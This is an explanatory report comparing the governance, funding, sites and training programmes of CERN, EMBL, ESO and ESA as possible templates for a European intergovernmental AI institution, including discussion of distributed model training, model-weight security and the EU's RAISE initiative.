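# EMBL, ESO and ESA as models for an international AI institution

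## The four organisations and the AI projects they might inspire

An intergovernmental research organisation is a scientific body that states set up by treaty, with its own legal personality, budget and staff. Europe has several. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) studies living systems and keeps public biological databases, the European Southern Observatory (ESO) builds and operates telescopes in Chile, and the European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites, rockets and space missions. Their members wanted to do work that a single country could not easily pay for or staff. Researchers and politicians now ask European governments to pool public money for artificial intelligence (AI) for similar reasons. If the governments agree, they will need to decide which of these organisations to copy.

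CERN is the usual model for an international AI institution, and "CERN for AI" has become a loose name for proposals that states jointly fund a public AI laboratory or computing facility. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, drew the comparison in her political guidelines for 2024–2029, where she proposed a European AI Research Council. *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, works the idea out in detail. *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a proposal from CLAIRE and euRobotics, two associations of AI and robotics organisations, cites CERN, ESA and the aircraft maker Airbus as proof that Europe can catch up when others lead in a technology. The three have little in common as institutions, since CERN's members share machines, ESA pays companies to build spacecraft, and Airbus is itself a company.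 CLAIRE and euRobotics then choose CERN as their model, with a central hub where researchers spend a fixed period before going home, although it is EMBL that has built its staffing around such departures.

### The common anatomy

CERN was the first of the four organisations. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, it was an explicit inspiration for the later ones in molecular biology and astronomy, which helps to explain why the four resemble each other on paper.

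Each organisation was founded by a convention, a treaty that sets out its purpose, who makes decisions and how the members pay. According to CERN, twelve states originally signed its convention. Article II of ESA's convention restricts the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes" and gives it an industrial policy alongside its scientific tasks (reproduced on an introductory page, ESA 2000, since updated). The drafters of an AI convention would immediately face the question of whether to limit the institution to peaceful purposes, because Juijn and colleagues want a joint AI institution to help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare.

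A council of member states governs each organisation and appoints a Director General, who manages the staff and reports to the council. CERN's Council usually appoints for five years and ESA's for four. A Director General can serve more than one term, as Xavier Barcons did at ESO from 2017 until September 2026. Every member state of CERN and ESA has one vote, whatever its size or financial contribution, and CERN's Council makes most decisions by simple majority. Each CERN member sends two delegates, one to represent its government and one to represent its scientists.

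The contribution scale is the table that fixes each member's share of the common budget, usually by national income. In its plainest form the calculation is

share of member *i* = national income of *i* ÷ combined national income of all members

and the member pays that share of whatever total the council has approved. Organisations refine the formula from time to time; CERN's Council adopted revised arrangements in December 2025. On the scale that followed, CERN expects CHF 1,232 million from its 25 members in 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of it (CHF 252 million), the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Italy 9.6%. Estonia pays 0.17%, or CHF 2.1 million. New members also pay to get in: Slovenia, which joined in June 2025, owed a special contribution of 1.25 times its annual payment. If the council excuses someone, the rest make up the difference. After it waived the 2025 payment of Ukraine,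 an associate member, the full members covered the missing CHF 1 million in proportion to their shares.

Each CERN member state has one vote but contributes according to its income, so the thirteen smallest contributors hold a majority of the votes while providing only about 12.5% of the members' money. CERN corrects for this in its Finance Committee. According to the cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee can recommend that document only with the support of a simple majority of the members voting, who must together pay at least 51% of all contributions. Since Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy provide 58%, no such recommendation can pass against all four of them. The final decision still rests with the Council, where a simple majority of states is enough. Any AI body with a much larger budget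 would have to establish how far its largest contributors will accept being outvoted.

The remaining parts concern the host state, the country where a site stands, which signs an agreement with the organisation on land, taxes and immunities. CERN's hosts are Switzerland and France. ESO's are Germany and Chile, although Chile is not a member. Immunities keep national authorities from interfering with the organisation's premises and property, and normally exempt its staff's salaries from national income tax. CERN levies an internal tax instead, which came to CHF 38 million in 2025. It enters this tax as both revenue and expense, so the budget balance does not change. Such privileges can take years to enforce. ESO's *Annual Report 2025* records income from a Chilean Supreme Court decision in a tax-reimbursement case that had run since 2012.

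ESO says its legal form is meant to keep it independent. Chatham House makes the same case for CERN, arguing that its convention, immunities and direct funding by governments make it better insulated from political pressure than even a national laboratory. This insulation is limited because governments make up CERN's council. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council suspended Russia's observer status, and in 2024 it let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse.

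### CERN as the baseline

CERN has the simplest layout of the four, with one main site made up of a campus at Meyrin, which straddles the Swiss–French border, and another at Prévessin in France. Its members share the same machines, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which accelerates protons and heavier ions and collides them inside a few detectors. Most of the people who use the machines work for other institutions. CERN employed about 3,700 people at the end of 2024 and served more than 12,400 visiting scientists from institutions in over 80 countries. All members pay into one core programme according to the contribution scale, so a government does not choose which accelerators to fund. Partner laboratories in the United States, Japan and Canada are also supplying magnets and other parts for the collider's current upgrade, but special contributions to that upgrade came to only CHF 6 million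 in 2025, compared with CHF 1,228 million in ordinary payments from members.

The other organisations differ from this layout in several ways. The figures below come from CERN, ESO, EMBL's report on 2025, *People, Processes, Places*, and the budget that ESA's Director General presented in January (Aschbacher 2026, *DG Annual Press Conference 2026*). The number of EMBL's members comes from its profile on the job site PolitJobs, and the forecast of ESA's staff comes from de Selding's *ESA staff rising by 13% in 2026*.

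| | CERN | EMBL | ESO | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954 | 1974 | 1962 | 1975 |
| Member states | 25 | 29 (as of 2024) | 16 | 23 |
| Sites | Two campuses on the Swiss–French border | Heidelberg, Barcelona, Grenoble, Hamburg, Hinxton, Rome | Headquarters near Munich; office in Santiago; three observatory sites in Chile | Headquarters in Paris; seven centres in six countries; launch base in French Guiana |
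| Staff | 2,681, plus 1,194 fellows and graduates (full-time equivalents, 2025) | 1,990, including postdocs and students (full-time equivalents, 2025) | About 800 (2025) | About 3,000 (2025); 3,400 planned for 2026 |
| Latest annual budget | CHF 1.40 billion (spent, 2025) | €358 million (spent, 2025) | €394 million (planned spending, 2026) | €8.26 billion (2026) |
| Share of income from members' contributions | 85% (2025) | 44% (2025) | 91% (2025) | 64% (2026) |
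| Main product | Particle beams and physics results | Research, data services, trained scientists | Telescopes and observing time | Satellites, missions and launchers |

ESA's budget is by far the largest, but €2.7 billion of it lies outside the agency's own activities and programmes, and the European Union supplies 23% of the total. ESA applies the income-based scale only to its mandatory activities. According to ESA's *Funding*, members decide whether to take part in everything else and how much to pay. EMBL gets less than half its income from ordinary contributions. Its researchers compete for grants from funders such as the European Research Council, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the National Institutes of Health in the United States.

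The organisations also differ in budget per staff member. EMBL's annual budget is about €180,000 per staff member, CERN's about CHF 360,000 (fellows and graduates included), ESO's nearly €500,000 in a year of heavy construction, and ESA's about €2.4 million. ESA's staff mostly specify, buy and supervise what industry builds. Under a rule known as geographic return, the agency promises members that their companies will receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the members pay.

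### Three things an AI institution might be

People who call for a CERN for AI may mean a research laboratory, a shared computing facility, or a programme that develops frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time. These projects need different staff, different rules and very different amounts of money.

Chatham House considers a research laboratory for AI safety, which would employ scientists and publish their findings. It could supply what profit-seeking companies tend to neglect, such as robustness tests for models, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. The laboratory would need its own data centres, but access to the most capable models might be its scarcest resource. It would be unlikely to control those models, so its researchers would depend on companies to let them examine the models and the data behind them. Chatham House also worries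 that safety researchers who move to a separate institution will see less of what goes on inside the companies. Salaries would probably take up much of the budget, as they do at EMBL, where staff costs make up 67% of spending.

A shared computing facility buys AI chips, keeps them running and gives outside users time on them. It provides compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which is often measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Europe already has such a body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which operates a network of supercomputers under EU law. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in its eight machines in 2024, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft reportedly aimed to own 1.8 million by the end of that year. The operator of a shared facility must choose among applicants, as ESO does. Astronomers sent ESO more than 2,700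 observing proposals in 2025, for a programme that delivered roughly 19,000 hours of observations.

A frontier programme commits itself to a product. The moonshot proposal, for example, aims to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI systems by the end of the decade. Concentrating researchers and chips in a few places matters much more for such a programme than for a laboratory. Thousands of chips exchange data at high speed during a large training run, and Juijn and colleagues argue that spreading them over every participating country would slow the work unacceptably. They propose one site for the researchers and one to five for the chips, joined by fast connections. Their cautionary example is ALT-EDIC, a consortium in which 16 EU states train language models in their own languages. Its budget was under €100 million, which they consider far too little for a competitive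 general-purpose model. CERN publishes its results as a matter of principle, whereas Juijn and colleagues want openness "where responsible" and high security where necessary.

Delay harms a frontier programme more than a laboratory or a computing facility. A laboratory can publish a useful method without owning the best model, and last year's chips are still useful to academics who have nothing better. But a frontier programme that falls a generation behind has failed in its purpose. Juijn and colleagues argue similarly that a half-funded effort is the riskier choice, because users in a winner-takes-most market may ignore the second-best model. They suggest that if the models disappoint, the institution can rent its chips to companies and universities. The frontier programme would then in effect become a computing facility.

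Their own plan mixes the three. They advise the EU against trying to beat American companies at the current approach to AI, and would divide the institution's compute among three to ten work programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, while also training some large models. They give three reasons for matching the companies' hardware even though the aim is to explore paths the companies ignore: any promising approach will eventually need scale, good researchers go where the compute is, and pursuing several approaches in parallel takes more compute than pursuing one. The second reason is the best supported, since they can point to academics who left for industry to test ideas at a larger scale. The first relies on the fact that models of many different designs have improved with more compute, and it is weaker for methods that nobody has yet tried to scale. Chatham House doubts the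 enterprise because technical research addresses only some of the risks of AI, and because a central institution may prove too expensive or too cumbersome.

### What the money would look like

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their itemised total is €31.5 billion, at 2024 chip prices:

- €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each of which holds two AI chips, at about €65,000 apiece;
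- €5 billion for the connections between them;
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment;
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff;
- €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations.

The energy figure looks too high given the stated assumptions. A load of 470 megawatts at 80% utilisation, with a quarter added for cooling and other overheads, costs about €0.9 billion over three years at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour. The difference hardly affects the total. The pay assumption matters more, because €500,000 per person per year is more than twice what CERN spends on an average staff member (about CHF 214,000 in 2025, including allowances and social contributions). An AI institution set up as an intergovernmental body would either have to pay above the usual salary scales for such bodies or lose candidates to AI companies.

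Spread evenly, the total comes to €10.5 billion a year, roughly what CERN, EMBL, ESO and ESA spend together. ESA is the closest comparison, because its members also commit money for several years at a time. In November 2025 they and their partners pledged €22.3 billion for the next three years, which ESA (2025) called the largest contributions in its history. The AI plan would cost about 40% more. If CERN's 25 members split the annual cost in proportion to their 2026 CERN contributions, Germany would pay about €2.1 billion a year and Estonia about €18 million. The request is modest compared with others in the field. Juijn and colleagues found proposals ranging from €25 billion to €110 billion, and CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for about €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, or by their estimate twelve times CERN's budget each year.

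The same sums look small beside company spending. When Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024, Microsoft was spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. At that rate, it would have spent the plan's three-year total in about half a year. Google had ordered at least 400,000 of the superchips, twice as many as the plan would buy. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 so that Europe could match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, and they noted that OpenAI and Microsoft planned much larger sites for the years after. Much of the companies' spending buys capacity for cloud customers, so it overstates what a public institution would need to train one competitive model. Still, with €35 billion, Europe would match the companies' infrastructure only briefly, if at all. The money would pay for a very large computing facility, or for a research laboratory many times the size of EMBL.

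The timing of the payments is also a problem. About €24.5 billion of the €31.5 billion is capital cost, most of which falls due before the first large model exists, while members of a treaty organisation pay their contributions in fairly even yearly amounts. ESO faces a smaller version of this problem with its Extremely Large Telescope. It plans to spend €394 million in 2026 against an income of €285 million, and it took out long-term loans in 2025. CERN had an accumulated budget deficit of CHF 220 million at the end of 2025. Both can spread the cost of a machine over the decades in which scientists will use it, but AI chips age much faster, and lenders and finance ministries would have to take that into account.

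Spending under the plan would be €3.5 million per employee per year. This is about ten times CERN's figure and closest to ESA's, because most of the money would go to suppliers. Governments that pay on this scale tend to ask where the contracts go, and this concern has shaped ESA far more than it has shaped CERN.

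## EMBL's sites: one laboratory in several countries

Governments that pay for a shared institution often want part of it on their own soil. EMBL has spread its sites across countries much more than CERN has. It runs six sites in five countries under one management, and its published history gives a scientific reason for each. Because EMBL wrote that history itself, it may leave out the bargaining between governments. But two of the sites are clearly where they are because of machines that could not be moved.

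### Why the sites are where they are

Ten states founded EMBL in July 1974, and according to EMBL's timeline, work began that year in Heidelberg and Hamburg. Heidelberg became the headquarters. Hamburg had DESY, a research centre where electrons circling in an accelerator gave off intense X-rays. Biologists use such X-rays to work out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. The biophysicist Ken Holmes was already using them to study muscle fibres in 1969. In 1975, EMBL signed an agreement for a permanent outstation at DESY.

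In the same year EMBL made a similar agreement with the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) in Grenoble, whose nuclear reactor supplies beams of neutrons. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), also in Grenoble, added X-rays in 1994. EMBL's council had agreed early on that the laboratory should support instruments that individual national laboratories would struggle to maintain, so EMBL's staff at both outstations help visiting biologists use machines that other organisations own.

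The later sites depend less on fixed equipment. Hinxton, near Cambridge, took over databases that had started in Heidelberg. The site at Monterotondo, outside Rome, opened as a centre for mouse biology five years after the council had committed to it. Its groups studied many topics, but all worked with mice (EMBL, 2016). In 2017 EMBL renamed it EMBL Rome and shifted its focus to neurobiology and epigenetics, the study of how cells control which genes they use. The Barcelona site, the first new one in almost twenty years, grew out of a unit that EMBL had run since 2006 with a local research centre, the CRG (Unilateral, *Barcelona tindrà una subseu del Laboratori Europeu de Biologia Molecular*, 2017).

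| Site | Open since | What the location offered | Main work today | Tied to a large machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 1974 | Headquarters | Basic research, microscopy, courses | No |
| Hamburg | 1974 | X-rays from DESY | Structure of proteins | Yes |
| Grenoble | 1975 | Neutrons from ILL, X-rays from ESRF | Structural and infection biology | Yes |
| Hinxton | 1994 | A separate home for the databases | Data services, computational biology | No |
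| Rome | 1999 | A campus for mouse research | Epigenetics, neurobiology | No |
| Barcelona | 2017 | An existing joint unit with the CRG | Imaging of tissues and organs | No |

For an AI institution, the equivalent of DESY would be a very large data centre with its own power supply. Some engineers would have reason to work next to the chips, but researchers could work elsewhere because they can use chips over a network, whereas a biologist with a protein crystal traditionally had to travel. The founders of an AI institution would therefore have more freedom than EMBL's did in choosing locations, which would also give governments more room to disagree about them.

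### What is central and what is local

One Director General leads all six sites. Tony Hyman took over on 31 March 2026, after one Director General had left for another institute and the interim successor, Peer Bork, had died in January, as Bionity's *Tony Hyman starts as EMBL Director General* (2026) reported. The members pay their contributions to EMBL as a whole, and a single scientific programme guides the sites' work. When a panel urged the Hinxton site to set clearer priorities for recruitment, the Director General's office replied that scientific excellence remained the primary criterion and that new appointments would follow the next EMBL programme. Scientists at every site also work under the same system of limited-term posts.

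The strongest central instrument is the scientific review. EMBL's *Unit Review Summaries* list reviews of Rome in 2020 and 2024, Hamburg in 2019 and 2023, and Grenoble in 2021 and 2025, so each site is reviewed about every four years. A panel spends three days with the unit and makes recommendations, and the Director General answers them in writing. EMBL (2026) reports that eleven experts, six of them from EMBL's Scientific Advisory Committee, reviewed Barcelona in April 2026 while the chair of EMBL's council observed. The 2025 Grenoble panel also had eleven experts, three of them from the committee (EMBL, 2025). Researchers in Barcelona thus answer to the same committee as researchers in Heidelberg, and delegates of the member states can observe the reviews.

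EMBL's arrangements for land, buildings and neighbouring institutes vary by site. It signed a separate agreement with Italy for the Rome site in 1999, and it depends on DESY, ILL and ESRF for the beams in Hamburg and Grenoble. Pay also varies, and during the 2020 review of Rome, doctoral students pointed to a gap between their pay and that at the German sites (EMBL, 2021). People can feel that some sites matter more than others even when a common employer applies one hiring standard in five countries.

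A host can also delay a site's development, as happened in Rome. The 2020 panel expected a refurbishment to repair severe deficiencies in the building and help the site grow. Four years later the work had stalled. According to EMBL (2024), the site could not expand, hire new group leaders or appoint a head until the renovation was complete. The panel advised EMBL to agree on a timetable with the host, present it to the council and prepare for the possibility that the work would never be finished. EMBL's central management could judge the science in Rome but could not complete the building on its own. An AI institution would face the same risk with electricity connections and building permits, and a four-year delay would be longer than a generation of chips.

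### Hinxton: a site that serves the world

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) at Hinxton is the EMBL site with the most users and the closest connection to AI. It grew out of the EMBL Data Library, which opened in Heidelberg in 1980 as the world's first central store of DNA sequences. Until then, scientists had submitted their sequences to journals. EMBL moved the library to Hinxton in 1993, and the institute opened there in 1994. It now maintains many databases on genes, proteins and other molecules, which anyone can use for free.

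EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) reports that users in EU countries alone sent these databases 5.4 billion requests from 6.1 million internet addresses in 2024, or about 170 requests per second. Requests are a crude measure, because one program can send thousands of them and many people can share an address. But they show that the service reaches far more people than could ever visit Hinxton. After the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, the institute kept serving EU researchers under EMBL's own treaty.

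Hinxton's service teams also do research. A panel of 16 experts reviewed the research side in March 2025 and found six research groups and three service teams whose leaders can spend 20% of their time on research. According to EMBL (2025), the panel called this arrangement a continuing success. The teams develop methods for checking data quality and then apply them to the databases they maintain. This supports keeping the people who run a service together with those who study its contents, but it provides little evidence about whether they also need to work near colleagues who do laboratory experiments, such as growing mouse tissue.

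The best-known product of these data is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein, which earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, credits the protein data that EMBL-EBI curated over decades. Laboratories around the world produced most of the experimental data, although the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes EMBL as the provider. EMBL-EBI is one of several institutions that maintain the international archive. It contributed by keeping the data complete, consistent and open for long enough that DeepMind could train a model on them. It also helped to publish the model's predictions in a public database, which opened in 2021.

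An AI institution could copy this division of labour. It could maintain training data, safety tests and records of model failures for companies and universities to use, much like the datasets that Chatham House wants a safety laboratory to provide. Such a service could be based almost anywhere with good connections. Its main problem would be funding. EMBL warns that many open biological databases depend on short-term competitive grants, sometimes from a single funder, and asks the EU for a dedicated programme with stable, long-term financing. EMBL would benefit from such a programme, but its warning is plausible because a database is only useful if it outlasts the grants that pay for it.

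EMBL-EBI's researchers use AI, for instance in a model called DELPHI that draws on health records to predict future illness and the risk of death, but the institute does not present itself as a builder of frontier models. When the 2025 panel asked what was distinctive about the institute's contribution, EMBL pointed to applied AI rather than foundational computer science, and to partnerships with specialists such as those in Cambridge.

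### What reviewers found about small sites

Reviewers praise the outstations for work that depends on their neighbours. EMBL (2022) reports that the 2021 panel described the beamlines (experimental stations) that EMBL leads at the ESRF synchrotron as world-leading. EMBL could not have achieved this from Heidelberg. The panel also expected the Grenoble researchers to collaborate with imaging specialists in Barcelona, Rome and Heidelberg, which would give a small site access to skills it lacks.

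The recurring complaint about the sites is that they are too small. The same panel thought Grenoble too small to take on a new subject such as neurobiology. The council had planned Rome with just four research groups, and panels criticised its lack of critical mass in 2020 and again in 2024, when they called it a longstanding challenge. Hinxton is better placed, with nine groups and teams doing research, more than 500 publications in the review period and plans to hire five more group leaders. Even there, the panel asked whether the groups should unite behind one major project, or "moonshot", and EMBL agreed to explore the idea.

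These reviews are limited as evidence because between a quarter and just over half of the experts on the recent panels belonged to EMBL's own advisory committee, and EMBL writes the published summaries. Each panel also looks at only one unit, and nobody in the process compares the cost of six administrations with that of one, or estimates what EMBL would have discovered with all its biologists in Heidelberg. The reviews do support a minimum size for each site. A small site with a strong neighbour and a narrow subject can do excellent work, but it will struggle to change direction. Since methods in AI change every few years, a network of small national sites would be a poor choice for an institution that has to keep up with them.

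### Training one model in several places

A shared computing facility can have several sites without much difficulty, because each user's job runs at one of them. Training a single large model is harder to split between sites. Usually, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different parts of the data. After each step, they exchange results so that all copies change in the same way.

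A rough calculation shows that the difficulty in training one model across two sites is the time needed to exchange updates. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, produces 800 gigabytes of updates. Two sites with a connection of one terabit per second need 6.4 seconds to exchange them. If each step takes ten seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange, training takes 64% longer. If the sites exchange updates only once every hundred steps, the delay is less than 1%. Distance hardly matters, because a signal takes only about five milliseconds to travel the 1,000 kilometres between Heidelberg and Barcelona.

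A model may learn less well when its copies drift apart between exchanges. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, and it learned as well as one trained the usual way. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), the team spread the exchanges out over time and let the chips keep computing during them, which cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold for models with billions of parameters. The company Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on chips on three continents. All of these models were much smaller than frontier models, so the results are encouraging for a frontier programme but not conclusive.

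Some later stages of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Different sites can generate the attempts independently and send them to a central trainer. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model, using chips that volunteers and companies around the world contributed.

Large companies have taken a more expensive route. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same training jobs. Both sites are enormous, which fits Juijn and colleagues' proposal for a few large sites. Microsoft's example suggests that a frontier programme can have several locations if each can hold and run a complete copy of the model and somebody pays for the lines between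 them.

The EU is already planning for several sites. In July 2026 it opened a call for seven AI "gigafactories", large computing sites for training advanced models, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). To work as one, the sites would need fast connections, compatible chips and software, and capacity reserved for the same weeks. Seven separate operators would have to negotiate these arrangements, which a common management like EMBL's could order.

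### Researchers and model weights

If chips can be housed at several sites, the case for a single site rests mostly on people and security. The Centre for Future Generations, which also published the plan by Juijn and colleagues, argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by combining huge computing resources with dense groups of excellent researchers. These companies did combine the two, but they also had far more money than their academic competitors, so their success doesn't show which factor mattered most. EMBL's experience better supports the weaker claim that people who depend on each other's work every day, like the service and research teams in Hinxton, gain from sharing a site, and that groups below a certain size struggle. A large AI institution could meet both conditions with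 two or three big campuses.

Security is a stronger reason to concentrate training in one place. A model's weights are the parameters it has after training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND recommend that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Training across sites makes this harder, because every site that trains a full copy of the model must hold its weights. In Prime Intellect's project, the weights had to reach each contributor that generated attempts, which did no harm because the company intended to publish them.

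Suppose each site has a 5% chance per year of having the weights stolen, and the sites' risks are independent. With one site the annual risk is 5%, and with five it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the total at 5%, each of the five sites would need an annual risk of about 1%. The true figures are unknown and the risks are not independent. Sites that share software may all be breached through the same flaw, while a site with careless guards adds a risk of its own. Still, extra copies can only add ways to steal the weights.

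EMBL offers little guidance on security, because it publishes its data and wants as many people as possible to copy them. Its legal form could even make security harder. If every site had immunity, five host agreements would have to settle who vets the staff, who investigates a theft and which country's intelligence service may help. The Centre for Future Generations mentions security as one reason for a concentrated structure, because it allows strict practices and different levels of access. An institution can get much of this benefit by concentrating only the model weights at one site. Researchers elsewhere could run experiments through a controlled connection that doesn't let them download the model. Those who need to inspect or change the weights directly would have to work at the secure site, or under equally strict rules at their own.

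### EDIRAS and the visible focal point

European researchers have argued about the same choice since April 2024. The European Commission asked the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how to speed up the responsible use of AI in research. In *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), the advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would give scientists of all disciplines public computing power, cloud services and training in AI, and a separate council would fund their research (Scientific Advice Mechanism, 2024).

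Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who chairs the research confederation CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), objected on the day the advice came out that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". Three of the advisers, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), quoted and answered this objection in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*. They had found no consensus among scientists on the question. They argued that AI can only help every field if all universities have fair access to the new resources, and that a central institute might draw the best people away from universities and companies, so governments would then need other policies to spread them out again.

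The two sides were partly describing different institutions. EDIRAS was to help historians, chemists and physicists use AI, which calls for the kind of service that Hinxton provides, whereas Hoos wanted an institution that builds AI. He was open to networks too, and the moonshot proposal that his confederation wrote with euRobotics places its hub at the centre of a broad network of AI centres across Europe. The advisers' worry about lost talent applies to any such hub, although the proposal's fixed-period stays would reduce the loss. Without a hub, however, universities may lose some of the same people to American companies.

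Grobert and colleagues also cited the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI, as a warning against centralisation. A review panel had called its central governance "a hindrance" because that governance did not represent the whole research community. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same case. A source quoted there describes a "weird virtual institute" with no core staff able to deliver results, where universities quarrelled with each other and with the public funder. The partner universities had paid in and expected to get more back.

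Both accounts can be right, because the panel complained about who sat on the board and the later critic about who did the work. An institute can have both a narrow board and scattered staff, which gives it the disadvantages of both models. EMBL is roughly the reverse, since its council represents all members and its own employees carry out the programme under one Director General. The Turing case is therefore weak evidence against a central site, and better evidence against letting partner institutions treat a joint budget as money to win back.

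### The joint paper and RAISE

Ursula von der Leyen's plan for a European AI Research Council made the dispute a practical one. During a public consultation in June 2025, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, EMBL's neighbour in Grenoble, submitted a common position. ESA did not sign it. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025) proposes a high-level AI Research Council that would set the strategy and oversee its implementation. A limited number of Centres of Excellence would carry out a focused research programme and offer services and training, working with existing networks such as CAIRNE. Some of these centres could be housed in large research organisations, including the four that signed.

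The paper also asks for a share of the EU's new AI computing sites to be reserved for scientific research, and offers the organisations' help in dividing it fairly. The organisations have an obvious interest in this plan, which would bring them new tasks and probably money, but they also have decades of practice in running shared facilities. Even CERN, which represents the single-site model in this debate, endorsed a federation of centres. But a centre inside CERN and another inside EMBL would have different employers and directors. The proposal gives no budget and leaves open whether the AI Research Council could move staff or money between centres, as EMBL's management can between its sites.

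EMBL was firmer in its separate submission to the same consultation, advising the EU to enlarge and connect successful organisations instead of creating entirely new ones. The Centre for Future Generations asked for a more centralised structure, with a hub that had its own researchers and computing power, links to projects across Europe, and independence from the Commission.

In October 2025 the Commission chose the loosest of these arrangements. Its Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, is a "virtual" institute that coordinates computing power, data, talent and research funding. Researchers take part through thematic networks, each covering one discipline or area of AI, and through a network of laboratories working on frontier AI. An EU-funded project supplies the initial secretariat, and an academic board may give advice. The Commission promised €108 million for a pilot under its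 research programme for 2026–27, which per year is about 15% of EMBL's annual spending. At the launch in November 2025 it also announced €75 million for training AI talent and access to the gigafactories (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). It said it wanted to double the programme's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion.

Hoos did not consider this a CERN for AI. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens describe the science strategy as largely a bundle of research calls and the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers. They give six reasons for CERN's success: its physical concentration, treaty, independence, mixed scientific and political council, stable funding, and the return of visiting researchers to their home institutions. EMBL's record supports most of this list but suggests that concentration is less essential, since EMBL has had the other five features,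 or close equivalents, for fifty years while spread across several sites. RAISE, by contrast, has neither a common site nor a common employer, and its funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

RAISE has grown since then, mainly as a meeting place. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission opened three online platforms and a scheme through which companies and foundations can pledge computing power, models, data or money. Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The Commission will review the pledges every year. The most ambitious project announced at the summit was a partnership between Mistral and CERN to develop what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics, a general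 model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Both partners have their own staff, budget and management, which RAISE still lacks.

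## EMBL's training mission and the attempt to copy it for AI

RAISE has no researchers of its own to train, whereas EMBL employs about 2,000 people and expects most of them to leave within nine years, preferably for a job in one of its member states. In return for their contributions, the member states get skilled people as well as discoveries. In 2018 a group of AI researchers asked European governments for a laboratory modelled on EMBL. Like EMBL, it would be founded by treaty and spread across several sites, but the group promised permanent jobs because companies were already hiring away the people it hoped to keep.

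### A duty in the treaty

Article II of EMBL's founding treaty, reproduced in *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), lists advanced teaching among the laboratory's purposes, alongside fundamental research and new instruments. The laboratory's programme must provide for training and workplaces for visiting scientists. The council can change these elements only by a unanimous vote, so any one government can keep training in the programme. Funding for training is easier to change, because the council adopts the annual budget by a qualified majority. In 2025, EMBL spent about €29 million, or 8% of its budget, on training and outreach. This figure probably understates EMBL's training effort, since young scientists learn mostly inside research groups.

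The nine-year limit is not in the treaty, which leaves terms of employment to staff rules that two-thirds of the member states can adopt. An AI convention could likewise include a duty to train people, which should survive changes of government, and leave contract lengths to staff rules. Contract lengths have to follow a job market that can shift within a year or two.

### From student to group leader

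EMBL started its international PhD programme in 1983. In 2025 it received 2,949 applications and admitted 49 students, about one in 60, compared with one in 37 between 2015 and 2019. According to EMBL's *Training* (2023), students in those earlier years took an average of 3.95 years to submit a thesis, and 92% completed one. About 70% come from member states. First-year students used to spend nine weeks on a course in Heidelberg, which EMBL planned to shorten as classes grew. A committee advises each student on the thesis. EMBL offers joint degrees with universities in 17 member states, and more than 700 students have earned one. These agreements keep students in touch with universities at home, where they may later look for work.

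A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, holds a PhD and works on a temporary contract before seeking a longer-term post. EMBL had 245 postdocs in 2025, when 63 arrived and 45 left. Of the 245, 47 held fellowships from EIPOD, a programme in which researchers design a project that joins at least two EMBL groups and may also involve a hospital or company. EMBL writes that the current version of the programme should prepare them for careers in industry as well as in universities.

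A newer scheme, ARISE, trains people to build and run research facilities. EMBL's *People, Processes, and Places* (2023) describes the leaders of such facilities as hard to recruit. ARISE fellows can spend part of their time with 46 partner organisations, 17 of them outside academia. An AI institution would have good reason to copy this scheme, because it would need engineers who can keep thousands of chips running as much as it would need theorists.

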